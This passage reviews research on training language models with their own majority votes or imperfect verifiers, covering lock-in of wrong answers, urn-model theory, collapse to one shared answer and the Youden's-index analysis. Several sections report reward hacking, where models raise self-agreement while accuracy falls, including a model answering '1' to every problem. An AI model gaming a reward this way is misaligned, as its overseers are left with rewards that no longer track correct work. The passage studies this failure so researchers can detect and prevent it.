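Along the average path of training, the probability of answer A always rises from 0.40 to 1, and that of the correct answer B falls from 0.35 to 0. In a real run, a few early groups that happen to contain more Bs than As can put B ahead, and later votes then favour B. How often this happens depends on how close the two answers start, how large the training steps are, and how the network links the answers.

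### Lock-in when the rewards are true

Chance can make a learner settle on the worse option even when every reward is accurate. *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès, 2004) describes a fund shared by two traders. Each day the owners check one trader, chosen with probability equal to that trader's share of the fund. If that trader had an outstanding day, they receive a fraction γ of the other's share. Trader A has an outstanding day with probability p_A, and trader B with a smaller probability p_B. This trial-and-reward rule underlies the replicator equation. If the shares followed their average path, A would always end up with the whole fund.

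In a single run, B can end up with the whole share instead. Each success by B multiplies A's share by 1 − γ, which makes the owners less likely to check A the next day. If they keep checking B, A's share falls geometrically. The daily chances of checking A then add up to a finite sum, so with positive probability the owners never check A again.

If A starts with a share x, Lamberton and colleagues prove that B wins with a probability of at least (1 − x)^(1/(γ·p_B)). They also prove an upper limit on this probability, which shrinks roughly in proportion to γ. Suppose A succeeds 80% of the time, B succeeds 60% of the time, and A starts with 35% of the fund. With γ = 0.5, B wins at least 24% of the time. With γ = 0.001, B wins at most 1.5% of the time.

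The better trader always wins if the steps shrink fast enough, as they do when the step in round n is 1/(n + 1). If they shrink like 1/√n, the worse trader can still win. An urn takes steps of the safe kind as it fills up, and the Pólya urn is the special case in which both traders always succeed. A training run with a constant step does not have this protection.

Noise doesn't help the better trader recover either. Pemantle shows that random draws move an urn away from an unstable mixture of colours, but here the unstable point is a share of zero. The owners almost never check a trader whose share is near zero, so the noise shrinks to zero as the share does.

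Unless the learner's baseline is too low, this failure requires the worse option, B, to earn rewards at least occasionally. If B never succeeded, A's share could only rise. When the baseline is too low, the learner can reinforce even an option that earns nothing.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with two options whose rewards are always 1 and 0. The learner follows the natural gradient. Let p be the probability of the better option, b the baseline and α the step size. Drawing the better option raises its logit by α(1 − b)/p, and drawing the worse one changes that logit by αb/(1 − p). The expected change is α for any baseline.

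But the individual steps differ greatly. At p = 0.5, a baseline of 0.5 raises the better option's logit by α after either draw. A baseline of −1 raises it by 4α after a good draw and lowers it by 2α after a bad one, because a reward of 0 counts as better than expected. This learner therefore reinforces whatever it draws, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. In their 100 runs at each of three step sizes, it settled on the worse option 5% of the time at the smallest step, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

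Variance doesn't explain these failures, although developers usually choose a baseline to reduce the variance of the updates. In a second test, three options gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the best one started with a probability of only 0.6%. Chung and colleagues compared two baselines that lay equally far above and below the one with the lowest variance, so both gave updates of equal variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best option, but some runs with the lower baseline and some with the lowest-variance baseline settled on the option with a reward of 0.7.

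The ordinary gradient is less prone to this trap because its updates shrink as an option becomes rare, which is also why it recovers slowly from lock-in. With two options and a baseline of −1, the better option's probability would fall only like 1/t during a run of bad draws, slowly enough that the learner is certain to draw it again eventually.

A baseline equal to the policy's expected reward also helps. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that this baseline can ensure the natural gradient converges to the best option. GRPO's baseline, the group's mean reward, estimates that expected reward. With an answer key, a group changes the policy only if it contains both right and wrong samples. Its mean reward then lies between 0 and 1, so the update favours the correct answer. If each answer has its own logit, bad luck can therefore delay B but can't make A win.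 A majority vote removes this protection, because luck helps decide which answer earns the reward.

### The chance of an upset

Hwang and colleagues derive the probability that the runner-up beats the initial leader under majority-vote rewards. Their lock-in law depends on three quantities:

- The gap is the difference between the two leading logits, which is 0.134 in the running example.
- The effective step η is the learning rate multiplied by how strongly an update moves the gap. If each answer has its own logit, η is simply the step size.
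- The accumulated noise σ measures how much the luck of the votes can shift the gap before one answer pulls away.

An example with two nearly tied answers, groups of eight and the group's mean reward as the baseline shows where σ comes from. At η = 0.1, chance in each vote shifts the gap between the answers with a standard deviation of about 0.045. Any existing gap also grows by about 4.1% per step on average, because the leading answer wins more of the votes.

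An early push therefore counts for more than a late one. A push in the first step grows along with the initial gap, while a push of equal size 24 steps later has less time to grow and counts only 37% as much. The sum of all the pushes, weighted this way, has a standard deviation of about 0.155 and is approximately normal because the pushes are numerous and small. The runner-up wins if this sum favors it by more than the initial gap.

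The standard deviation of the sum is √η·σ. Making the step ten times smaller makes each push ten times smaller, but about ten times as many pushes arrive before the leader pulls away. The variance therefore falls by a factor of ten, and the standard deviation by √10. For two answers, σ² = v/(2r), where v is the variance of a push divided by η² and r is the growth rate of the gap divided by η. Here v is 0.198 and r is 0.410, so σ is 0.49. The law is

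P(runner-up wins) ≈ Φᶜ(gap/(√η·σ)),

where Φᶜ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x.

In the running example, the third answer C lowers σ slightly, to 0.461. The table shows how often B would overtake A and win.

| Step η | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.253 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.146 | 18% |
| 0.03 | 0.080 | 4.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.2% |

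Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, has roughly the same effect as doubling the step. At η = 0.1, it would raise B's chance of winning to about a quarter.

A smaller step thus makes the outcome more predictable but not more accurate. Here the correct answer, B, starts behind, so small steps almost guarantee that the wrong answer wins. If B had started ahead, small steps would have helped it stay there.

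Larger groups also reduce the effect of chance. Each vote still changes the gap between two close answers by about the same amount, but a lead grows faster, so chance has less time to affect which answer wins.

The law is exact only in the limit of small steps, where trailing answers such as C have no chance of winning, but it is still accurate at practical step sizes. Hwang and colleagues simulated races with the leader at 0.40, the runner-up at 0.30 or 0.35, and six other answers sharing the rest. On average, the law's prediction was off by about 0.1 percentage points at η = 0.1 and by 1.4 points at η = 1.

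In most runs, the winner is settled well before the policy looks concentrated. In one simulated example with η = 0.02, the answer that started second won 30% of the time. In 90% of the runs, the lead last changed long before the typical run reached a probability of 0.95. A developer who waits for a policy to look concentrated before intervening will usually be too late to affect which answer wins.

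### How shared parameters tilt the race

In a network, an update to one answer also moves the logits of the others. Hwang and colleagues describe this effect with a kernel, a table of how far an update to one logit moves the other for each pair of answers. The kernel can favour one of the two leading answers even if both have equal votes.

1. Suppose A and B are exactly tied. The votes favour neither on average, but C trails and loses votes, so the updates keep pushing its logit down.
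2. If the kernel links C more strongly to A than to B, each push on C drags A down more than B.
3. This drag has the same direction in every step. Over the course of the race it adds up to an amount that hardly depends on the step size, whereas the random pushes add up to something proportional to √η.
4. A therefore needs a head start to have an even chance. The separatrix, which would otherwise run through the tie, now runs through that head start.

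The corrected formula subtracts the required head start from the gap and adjusts σ slightly. Hwang and colleagues analyse an example kernel with a quarter of the probability on a third answer. In that kernel, the leader needs a head start of 0.083. If the running example had this kernel, B's chance of winning would be 37% instead of 18% at η = 0.1, and 14% instead of 0.2% at η = 0.01.

When the gap is smaller than the head start, the step size has the opposite effect. If A led by only 0.05, smaller steps would make B more certain to win, even though A started ahead. The answer probabilities alone would not be enough to predict that A will probably lose.

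A kernel can also allow an answer that starts in third place to win. Hwang and colleagues construct a case in which two leading answers start at 0.30 each and two trailing answers start at 0.25 and 0.15. The kernel links the two trailing answers negatively, so lowering the last one raises the other. The answer that started at 0.25 won 90% of the simulated runs.

### Predictions made before training

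Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on real networks using MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option multiple-choice questions. They selected 500 questions for each of three instruction-tuned models: a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters and two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so the policy was the softmax of ten logits. In the main experiment, each run trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, on one question until one letter's probability reached 0.95.

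Before training, the researchers measured the kernel for each run and simulated the race 2,000 times with the kernel held at its starting value. They fixed these predictions in advance and fitted no constants to the outcomes. They compared the predictions with those of a logistic regression on the starting gap, the largest probability and the entropy. The regression had an advantage because they fitted it to actual outcomes on half of the questions to predict the other half.

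The table compares Brier scores for predicting whether the initial leader would win. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 if the leader won, 0 if not), so lower is better. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

| Model | Runs scored | Simulation | Fitted regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2,002 | 0.149 | 0.224 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 917 | 0.143 | 0.227 |
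| Qwen2.5-7B | 418 | 0.117 | 0.183 |

These scores cover only runs where the simulation gave the leader between a 1% and a 99% chance of losing, so easy cases don't improve them. The corrected formula did almost as well as the simulation on runs where the two leaders were expected to stay ahead of the other letters. On such runs with the smaller Qwen model, it scored 0.146, while the law without the kernel correction scored 0.243, barely better than always predicting 50%. The uncorrected law fit the outcomes only with a step 12 to 40 times larger than the real one, so the links between answers evidently matter a great deal in practice.

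As expected, correct runners-up won more often with smaller groups, though the wrong leader still usually won. On questions where the smaller Qwen model's leading answer was wrong and its runner-up was right, the right answer won 19.2% of runs with groups of four and 11.8% with groups of 32. The simulation predicted 18.5% and 11.1%.

The predicted probabilities were better at ranking the runs than at giving exact odds. Hwang and colleagues measured a calibration slope, which is 1 when the odds are right, lower when the predictions are too extreme and higher when they are too cautious. The slope was 0.84 for the smaller Qwen model, 0.80 for Llama and 1.56 for the larger Qwen model. Hwang and colleagues aimed to show that the slope was between 0.8 and 1.25, but could not establish this for any of the three models.

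Some of the errors have known causes. The kernel grows late in training, so real races ended sooner than the simulated ones. The theory also leaves out the effect of momentum, which carries part of each optimiser update into the next. Momentum made the leader win 2.3 percentage points less often.

In 1,792 decided questions, no other answer later overtook the winner. These questions came from sets of 64 that shared one adapter, so lock-in held even where questions influence each other.

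The predictions were fixed in advance, so this is strong evidence, but only for a narrow setting. The training had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy (a KL term), no clipping of large updates and no exploration term. The kernel is also easy to measure when there are only ten possible letters. In ordinary mathematics problems, an answer's probability is spread over a vast number of texts, and nobody has shown that the same calculation works there. If it did, developers could find the questions whose outcome was still undecided and use their limited supply of checked answers on those.

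### When correct answers disappear

For longer responses, the available evidence comes from watching the votes during training. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked every problem while training three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on majority votes. Their main signal, which requires no answer key, is the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next.

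The flip rate typically rose early and then collapsed, and accuracy fell only afterwards. We would expect this order from the lock-in law, since votes switch between answers while the counts are close and stop switching once one answer has won. Lin and colleagues call the early period the extinction window, because correct answers can still gain votes then but rarely recover later. On MATH-500 the window lasted about the first third of training, and on the harder AIME problems it ended sooner.

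The clearest example is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. Among problems that got much worse or stayed wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none in the final third. It made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after the flip rate collapsed.

The fall to zero is partly because Lin and colleagues included only problems that ended badly. The starting figure is more informative. A correct answer that wins most of the early votes should seldom lose by bad luck alone, particularly with 64 votes per problem. Links between answers, or between problems, are a more likely cause. The training settings may also have contributed, because Lin and colleagues split each batch of eight problems into successive updates on one problem at a time, and He and colleagues found that this kind of splitting speeds up collapse.

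Lin and colleagues also argue that majority voting makes models worse at far more problems than it teaches them to solve. For the Llama model on MATH-500, they count 53.8% of problems as degraded and 0.2% as learned. The figures are 13.8% and 0.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 0.8% and 0.4% for Qwen3-4B.

This comparison is lopsided because the two categories have different thresholds. A problem counts as degraded if its accuracy starts at 50% or more and falls by over 20 points. It counts as learned if its accuracy rises from below 15% to at least 50%, so an improvement from 30% to 90% counts as neither.

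The Llama figures are also hard to reconcile with the rise in accuracy, from 43.9% to 52.1%, that Lin and colleagues report for the same training. Accuracy on the degraded problems fell by 63 points on average, to 37% at most. Even if every other category finished at the top of its range, overall accuracy would be only about 45%. Both sets of figures can be correct only if they come from different points in training or use different measures of accuracy. The Llama result is therefore better evidence that some correct answers disappear than of how many do.

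To keep correct answers alive, Lin and colleagues propose a method called TTRL-Guard, which makes three changes to the training:

- It reduces the reward on a problem while its majority answer keeps changing.
- During that period, it also gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the samples.
- Once a contested problem has settled, it skips most further updates on that problem.

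The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | Majority votes | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

For Llama on MATH-500, the share of problems with a marked decline fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. The share that stayed wrong throughout barely changed, going from 36.4% to 35.2%. The method mostly preserves correct answers the model already gives.

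The lock-in law suggests why. Reducing the reward while two answers are close acts like a smaller step, which makes the initial leader more likely to win whether or not it is right. Skipping updates on settled problems keeps wrong answers in place as well as right ones. Only the minority reward helps the runner-up, and it helps right and wrong answers equally. Accuracy fell when Lin and colleagues increased the weight of this reward beyond their default.

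In the reported results, TTRL-Guard works best when a model starts with an accuracy of roughly 30% to 70%. Below that range, the model produces too few correct answers to protect, and above it, few problems are at risk. The settings also need adjusting for each dataset. Choosing them by accuracy requires some checked answers, which majority voting was meant to make unnecessary.

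## Why training on many problems can produce one answer for all

The model that Shafayat and colleagues trained answered "1" to every problem. If answers competed separately within each problem, different problems would end up with different answers. Whether training leads to one answer for everything seems to depend on how many problems the model trains on.

### The size of the training set

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes, using six random subsets of DAPO. Every run took 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the runs differed only in how many different problems they used and how often each one repeated.

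| Problems in the set | Average visits to each problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Reward hacking |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Reward hacking |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Reward hacking |

Reward hacking here means that agreement among the samples kept rising while accuracy fell. Repeating the training on the three smallest problem sets with three random seeds gave the same result. The model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

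If each problem behaved like a separate urn, the opposite pattern would appear. The model would have many chances to lock in a wrong answer on a problem that comes up 600 times, while one or two updates should hardly change its answer. The cause must be something that builds up across problems.

He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally, as if it were memorising isolated facts, while a large set forces a general change. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 for the policy trained on 32 problems and about twice that for the one trained on 512. This is consistent with their explanation, but it doesn't show why a general change should do harm.

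Training on a small set of problems doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition, accuracy rose and stayed up. But Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where nearly all the majority votes were wrong. Agreement among the model's answers approached 100% and accuracy fell to zero. The model could have reached that result by locking in a separate wrong answer for each problem, so a small set may prevent collapse to one shared answer without preventing wrong answers.

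### Linked urns

Probability theorists have studied when separate reinforcement processes settle on the same outcome. *Synchronization of Reinforced Stochastic Processes with a Network-based Interaction* (Aletti, Crimaldi and Ghiglietti, 2016) places a Pólya-style urn at each point of a network. Each urn adds a red ball with a probability equal to a weighted average of the red shares in the urns that influence it, usually including itself. If every urn can influence every other, directly or through other urns, all the red shares converge to the same random limit, even when the links are very weak.

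Urns that agree in this way can all settle on the same mix of both colours, so agreement is not the same as collapse. Stronger reinforcement makes a single winner possible, but it also allows linked urns to disagree permanently. *Interacting urn models with strong reinforcement* (Qin, 2023) analyses two urns where each draw comes from the combined contents with probability p and from the urn's own contents otherwise. Suppose a colour with k balls has weight k². If p is at least 1/2, one colour always takes over both urns. If p is 1/12, there is a positive probability that one urn ends up about 96% red and the other about 96% black.

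Crimaldi, Louis and Minelli (2020), in *Interacting non-linear reinforced stochastic processes*, find a similar threshold for urns that usually follow the majority of three draws. If the average share across all urns has a weight of at least one third in each urn's next step, the urns always end up with the same share. If the weight is smaller, they can split into two lasting groups with different shares.

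These results explain how linked problems could keep different answers or converge on one, but not why the number of problems matters. The one-third threshold is the same for two urns as for two thousand, because every urn receives a ball in every round. In a training run with a fixed batch size, adding problems makes each one come up less often.

These urns also influence each other differently from the way problems do in a language model. Other urns influence what an urn draws, but the new ball goes only into the urn that made the draw. A language model samples each answer from its policy for that problem, and the resulting update also affects its policy for other problems. *Interacting Stochastic Systems with Agent-Based Sampling and Connection-Based Reinforcement* (2026) uses separate networks for influence on sampling and influence on reinforcement.

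### A model with one shared parameter

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of set size. The model has N problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. Problem i has the logit

z_i = u_i + λv,

and a positive logit means that + is ahead. The parameter u_i affects only problem i, while v affects every problem, and λ sets how strongly. In a language model, v could stand for anything that pushes all answers the same way, such as a preference for a particular number or format.

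Suppose the training program samples three answers to a problem and rewards the majority. If p is the probability of +, the average update to the logit is proportional to

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This expression also applies to the urn that adds the majority colour of three draws, but here it gives the change in a logit. It is positive when + is more likely and negative when − is more likely, so on each problem the more likely answer becomes even more likely.

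The two kinds of parameter learn at different speeds. As N grows, each problem appears in a smaller fraction of the batches, so u_i changes at an average rate of ηF(z_i)/N per step, where η is the step size. The shared parameter v receives updates from every batch, so adding problems doesn't slow it down. Together these give

z_i′ = (η/N)·F(z_i) + η·λ²·⟨F⟩,

where ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all the problems. The coupling λ appears squared because it first scales the effect of a problem's update on v and then the effect of v on the logits. Relative to a problem's own term, the shared term has a weight of λ²N. Adding problems therefore has much the same effect as strengthening the links between urns.

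**The unstable range.** Suppose half the problems have the logit a and half have −a. Their pushes on v cancel, so ⟨F⟩ is zero. Now suppose that luck in the early samples raises every logit by a small amount w. The average push becomes

[F(a + w) − F(a − w)]/2 ≈ F′(a)·w.

With a = 0.5 and w = 0.1, the problems that favor + push the shift up with a strength of 0.067 and the others push it down with a strength of 0.047, so it grows. With a = 2, the upward push is 0.076 and the downward push is 0.084, so the shift shrinks.

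The change happens where F peaks. Writing q for p − 1/2 gives F = q/2 − 2q³, which has zero slope when q² = 1/12. The preferred answer then has a probability of about 0.79, or a logit of ln(2 + √3) ≈ 1.32. Problems below that level amplify a shared shift, and problems above it damp the shift.

**The critical size.** Each problem's own sharpening eventually carries it out of the unstable range, so the shared shift has only a limited time to grow. During that time, a grows at the rate ηF(a)/N and w at the rate ηλ²F′(a)w. Dividing the second rate by the first, and by w, gives

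d(ln w)/da = λ²N·F′(a)/F(a).

Integrating from the initial a to the edge of the range shows that the shift grows by a factor of e^Λ, where Λ = λ²N·ln[F*/F(a)] and F* is the peak value of F, about 0.096. If the shift starts at size δ, it can reverse the problems that prefer the other answer once δ·e^Λ is roughly 1. The critical number of problems is therefore

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²·ln[F*/F(a)]).

Here δ comes from sampling noise, λ is the coupling strength, and a is the size of the initial logits. Because δ appears inside a logarithm, the amount of noise has only a modest effect on N_c.

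With an initial logit of 0.5, which gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.62, and λ = 0.1, F(a) is 0.058 and ln[F*/F(a)] is 0.514. The shared shift grows by a factor of 1.7 with 100 problems, 13 with 500 and 170 with 1,000. In Ding's simulations, collapse begins at Λ ≈ 2.6. Substituting 2.6 for ln(1/δ) gives a critical size of 2.6/(0.01 × 0.514), or about 500 problems.

This is close to the boundary that He and colleagues found, but the agreement is not evidence for the model, because Ding chose λ = 0.1 for illustration and nobody has measured this coupling in a language model. The same formula gives about 126 problems with λ = 0.2 and about 2,000 with λ = 0.05.

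In this model, the shared shift grows with every step, even if no problem repeats, so answers to a large set of problems can collapse into one within a single pass. This would explain the run in which Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy fall after the AI model had trained on about half of DAPO.

### Simulated training runs

Ding simulated the model with random batches, three samples per problem and actual votes. The initial majority was right on 80% of problems. With λ = 0.1 and an initial logit of 0.5, the fitted critical size was 536. In runs that collapsed, the majority-vote reward reached 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%, because the model gave every problem the same answer. In runs well below the critical size, accuracy stayed near 80%.

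The critical size changed much as the formula predicts. Increasing λ eightfold lowered it from 5,750 to 60, while raising the initial logit from 0.15 to 1.1 increased it from 189 to 8,740. Making the batch 16 times larger raised it only from 355 to 765. When every logit started above 1.32, no problem's answer changed in 288 runs, even with very large sets and up to ten times as much training.

A model that is confident on most problems can still collapse if it is uncertain on enough of the others. When 30% of problems had a logit of 0.3 and the rest had a logit of 2, the critical size was about 14,700.

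A comparison by He and colleagues is consistent with this effect of confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model from the same family fine-tuned on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5-1.5B started with higher entropy, and its reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200, while the fine-tuned model's stayed above 80%. The two models differ in more than confidence, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

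Larger groups of samples could both speed up training and raise the number of problems needed for collapse, which would reconcile two results that seem to conflict. In Ding's simulations with GRPO, going from three samples per problem to 16 raised this critical size from 548 to 1,557. Ding measured whether a run collapsed, and adjusted the step size to keep the speed of sharpening roughly equal across group sizes. In contrast, He and colleagues measured how soon collapse came on a very large set of problems, and found that it came sooner with more samples per problem.

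The choice of optimiser matters more. With Adam, the critical size was about nine times larger at the same λ.

Some links between problems protect against collapse. If training on one problem makes the model surer of its existing answers to the others, all the problems leave the unstable range sooner. With λ = 0.1, a protective link half as strong prevented collapse in every simulation, up to 32,768 problems. Wilson and colleagues found that correct votes reinforce each other across problems early in training, which may be a real example of such a link.

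### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding first trained it on correct labels until its accuracy was between 82% and 92%, depending on the version, and then on its own majority votes.

In the standard version, collapse became more common with more problems. For one starting network, none of the six runs with 16 problems collapsed, while all six did at every size from 512 problems up. Collapse also became more common when a higher sampling temperature made the initial answers less certain. For a network that started at 89% accuracy, 17 of 42 runs collapsed at temperature 1, 35 at temperature 2 and 38 at temperature 3.

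To remove the shared direction, Ding ran the network on each input twice, once with the input's two halves swapped, and subtracted the second logit from the first. This cancels any change that raises the logit equally on every input. Ding then restored a shared direction by adding an adjustable bias to the output. The table gives the strength of this direction as the effect that an update on one problem has on other problems through the bias, divided by its effect on that problem's own logit without the bias.

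| Strength of the restored link | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 168 |
| 0.3 | 132 of 168 |
| 1 | 167 of 168 |
| 3 | 168 of 168 |

The zero in the first row is partly due to the network's design. Swapping the halves of an input always reverses this network's answer, so it must answer + to exactly half of all possible inputs. The other rows are more informative because training did not have to use the bias. A stronger bias still made collapse more frequent, as the theory predicts.

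The theory was much less successful at predicting individual cases. Ding measured the links between problems before training and used them to simulate each run. These links describe how an update to one logit moves others, like the kernel that Hwang and colleagues measured, but they connect different problems. The simulations correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse for 71% of the 154 settings, slightly below the 73% that would have come from always predicting collapse.

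The simulations also underestimated the risk of collapse, with an average predicted probability of 46% when 71% of runs collapsed. They were better at ranking risk. When a run that collapsed was paired with one that didn't, the collapsed run had the higher predicted risk 87% of the time. But much of that success came from separating the networks with no shared direction from the others. For the standard networks alone, the predictions were right in 67% of settings, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 81%. The network with 17 collapses at temperature 1 had a predicted amplification of almost zero.

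One reason is that the links change during training. In one network with a restored bias, the protective link fell from 0.42 to 0.07 within one pass through the data. The links changed much less in the standard networks, so their errors need another explanation. A developer could use such measurements to compare risks, but not to show that a training run is safe.

### Rewarding balanced answers

An obvious way to keep a model from drifting towards one answer for every problem is to reward variety across problems. Ding added a bonus proportional to the entropy of the average answer distribution in each batch. This bonus lets the model become certain about every problem as long as the answers across the batch stay balanced, unlike an exploration term that keeps the model trying several answers to one problem.

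In the model with one shared parameter, the bonus stops a shared shift from growing if its weight exceeds F′(a)/(4[p(1 − p)]²), where p is the probability of the preferred answer. This threshold is never above one half. Consistent with this, the simulations showed no collapse at weights of 0.5 or more, and accuracy stayed at 78%.

The bonus also prevented a single answer from taking over in the Transformer, but it didn't preserve accuracy. Without the bonus, seven of eight runs collapsed. With a bonus weight of 0.5 or more, none of the 24 runs did, but accuracy still fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The network's answers were confident and evenly balanced, but had almost nothing to do with the sums.

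This happened because a network has many shared directions. One direction might push a large group of inputs towards + and an equally large group towards −, which leaves the overall balance unchanged. When the bonus blocked the direction that moved every answer the same way, the next strongest direction took its place. A developer who tracks only how varied the answers are could miss this failure. Ye and colleagues saw the number of different answers in each batch shrink as accuracy fell, but with a bonus like this one, accuracy could fall without that number shrinking.

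## Imperfect verifiers and models that judge themselves

An answer key is always right, while a majority vote is wrong whenever the most common answer is wrong. Most scorers fall between these two in reliability. A test suite can miss a bug, and a language model acting as a judge can approve a bad argument. Such errors might only slow training, or they might send it in the wrong direction.

### When errors reverse the direction

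In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find that for GRPO, the direction depends on the verifier's Youden's index, J = a − b, where a is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct output and b is the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. A perfect verifier has J = 1, one that accepts outputs by coin flip has J = 0, and one that accepts incorrect outputs more often than correct ones has a negative J.

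Let p be the total probability of incorrect outputs, and suppose for now that one logit controls it.

1. The average reward is q = a(1 − p) + bp, which equals a − Jp.
2. GRPO subtracts this average and divides by the standard deviation, σ = √(q(1 − q)). Correct outputs then have an average advantage of Jp/σ, and incorrect ones have −J(1 − p)/σ. The difference between them is J/σ.
3. The policy gradient changes the logit of the incorrect outputs at an average rate of −η·p(1 − p)·J/σ, where η is the step size.
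4. A change in the logit changes the probability by a further factor of p(1 − p), which gives

p′ = −η·(J/σ)·[p(1 − p)]².

The factors other than J are all positive, so incorrect outputs become rarer if J is positive and more common if J is negative. If J is zero, their share drifts at random, with no average tendency to rise or fall.

In the running example, the correct answer B has probability 0.35, so p is 0.65. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones has J = 0.5. The average advantage is then +0.65 for a correct answer and −0.35 for an incorrect one. Training still favours B, but p falls at about half the speed it would with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues describe this as a change in the rate of learning, not in its outcome.

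### Corrupting the test results on purpose

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They ran each program against a test suite and then flipped the result at random with chosen probabilities. They trained the model five times at each setting, each time making two passes through 10,239 problems with eight programs per problem. The table shows pass@1 on 594 other problems, where the untrained model scored about 12.8%.

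| J | Incorrect programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changed where the theory predicts. The runs with a positive J still had very different accuracies when training stopped, so it is unclear whether they would all eventually reach the same accuracy.

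The collapse at J = −0.1 is much larger than the formula suggests. For a problem at the model's starting accuracy, the average push towards wrong programs at J = −0.1 is less than a third as strong as the push towards correct ones in either setting with J = 0.3. Yet accuracy fell by 12.6 points at J = −0.1 and rose by only two or three points at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that some programs grew too long and automatically received a reward of zero, which would have lowered J further. Shared parameters may also have contributed, since a single habit such as broken syntax makes the program for every problem wrong.

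The type of error matters too. In the two settings with J = 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. Rad and colleagues connect this to how fast p falls late in training, but their late rates imply the opposite. With very large groups, p eventually falls like 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a correct program, and only like 1/t if it sometimes does.

The formula does explain the result early on, when most programs are wrong. If the verifier rejects most correct programs and all wrong ones, rewards are rare and σ is small, which makes the updates larger. On a problem the model solves 13% of the time, the updates are 2.3 times as large as when the verifier accepts 70% of wrong programs. For groups of eight, which often contain no reward, the ratio is only about 1.25.

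### Why one correct solution crowds out the others

A positive J protects correct solutions as a class, but not individually. All correct solutions have the same average advantage, Jp/σ, and the ordinary gradient favours the more common of two answers with equal rewards. Even when the verifier is perfect, the logit gap between two correct solutions grows in proportion to the difference between their probabilities, as it did under the agreement reward.

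Let y_i be one solution's share of all correct outputs. Rad and colleagues derive

y_i′ = κ·y_i(y_i − Σ y_j²),

where κ is positive whenever J is. If three correct solutions have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum of squares is 0.38. Only the first share is above that, so it grows and the other two shrink. The competition slows as incorrect outputs disappear, because the advantage of a correct output is proportional to p, but under the equation it never stops.

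Incorrect answers instead become more equally likely as they disappear, because the most common one receives penalties most often. Spreading probability over many outputs also slows learning. With ten equally likely correct solutions and ten equally likely incorrect ones, p falls a tenth as fast as it would with one of each.

Crowding out can even favour a wrong answer. The theory assumes that every incorrect output has the same chance of acceptance. This is true when researchers flip results at random, but a test suite that misses a particular bug misses it every time. Suppose a checker in the running example always accepts A and B and always rejects C. It accepts every correct sample and 62% of the incorrect ones, so J is 0.38 and B gains at first. But as C disappears, nearly all the remaining incorrect samples are As, and J falls towards zero. Because A and B get the same reward and A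 started ahead, A eventually crowds out the correct answer.

A positive J at the start of training therefore guarantees success only if the verifier's errors don't depend on which wrong answer it sees.

### The index of a majority vote

Majority voting is an extreme case of a verifier whose errors depend on the answer. In the running example, A wins the vote when the group is large. The vote then rejects every correct sample and accepts every A, which is 0.40/0.65 of the incorrect samples, so J is about −0.62, worse than a coin flip. On a problem where the correct answer is the most common, the same voting rule accepts every correct sample and no incorrect ones, so J is 1.

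J also changes with the policy. Once A reaches 0.90 and the other two answers have 0.05 each, J is −0.95, so the vote becomes a worse judge as the model becomes more confident.

With a softer rule, J can change sign during training. Suppose a scorer accepts an answer if one further sample matches it, which on average gives the agreement reward. At the start, it accepts B with probability 0.35 and incorrect answers with an average probability of 0.342, so J is slightly positive. On the average path of the replicator equation, when A's probability has reached 0.50, B's is about 0.34 and J is about −0.08. B's probability therefore rises briefly under the agreement reward before it falls.

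The index also detects failures that are not apparent from the accuracy of the rewards. In the earlier example where a vote among 64 responses picked a wrong answer, 77% of the rewards were correct, but J was −0.17.

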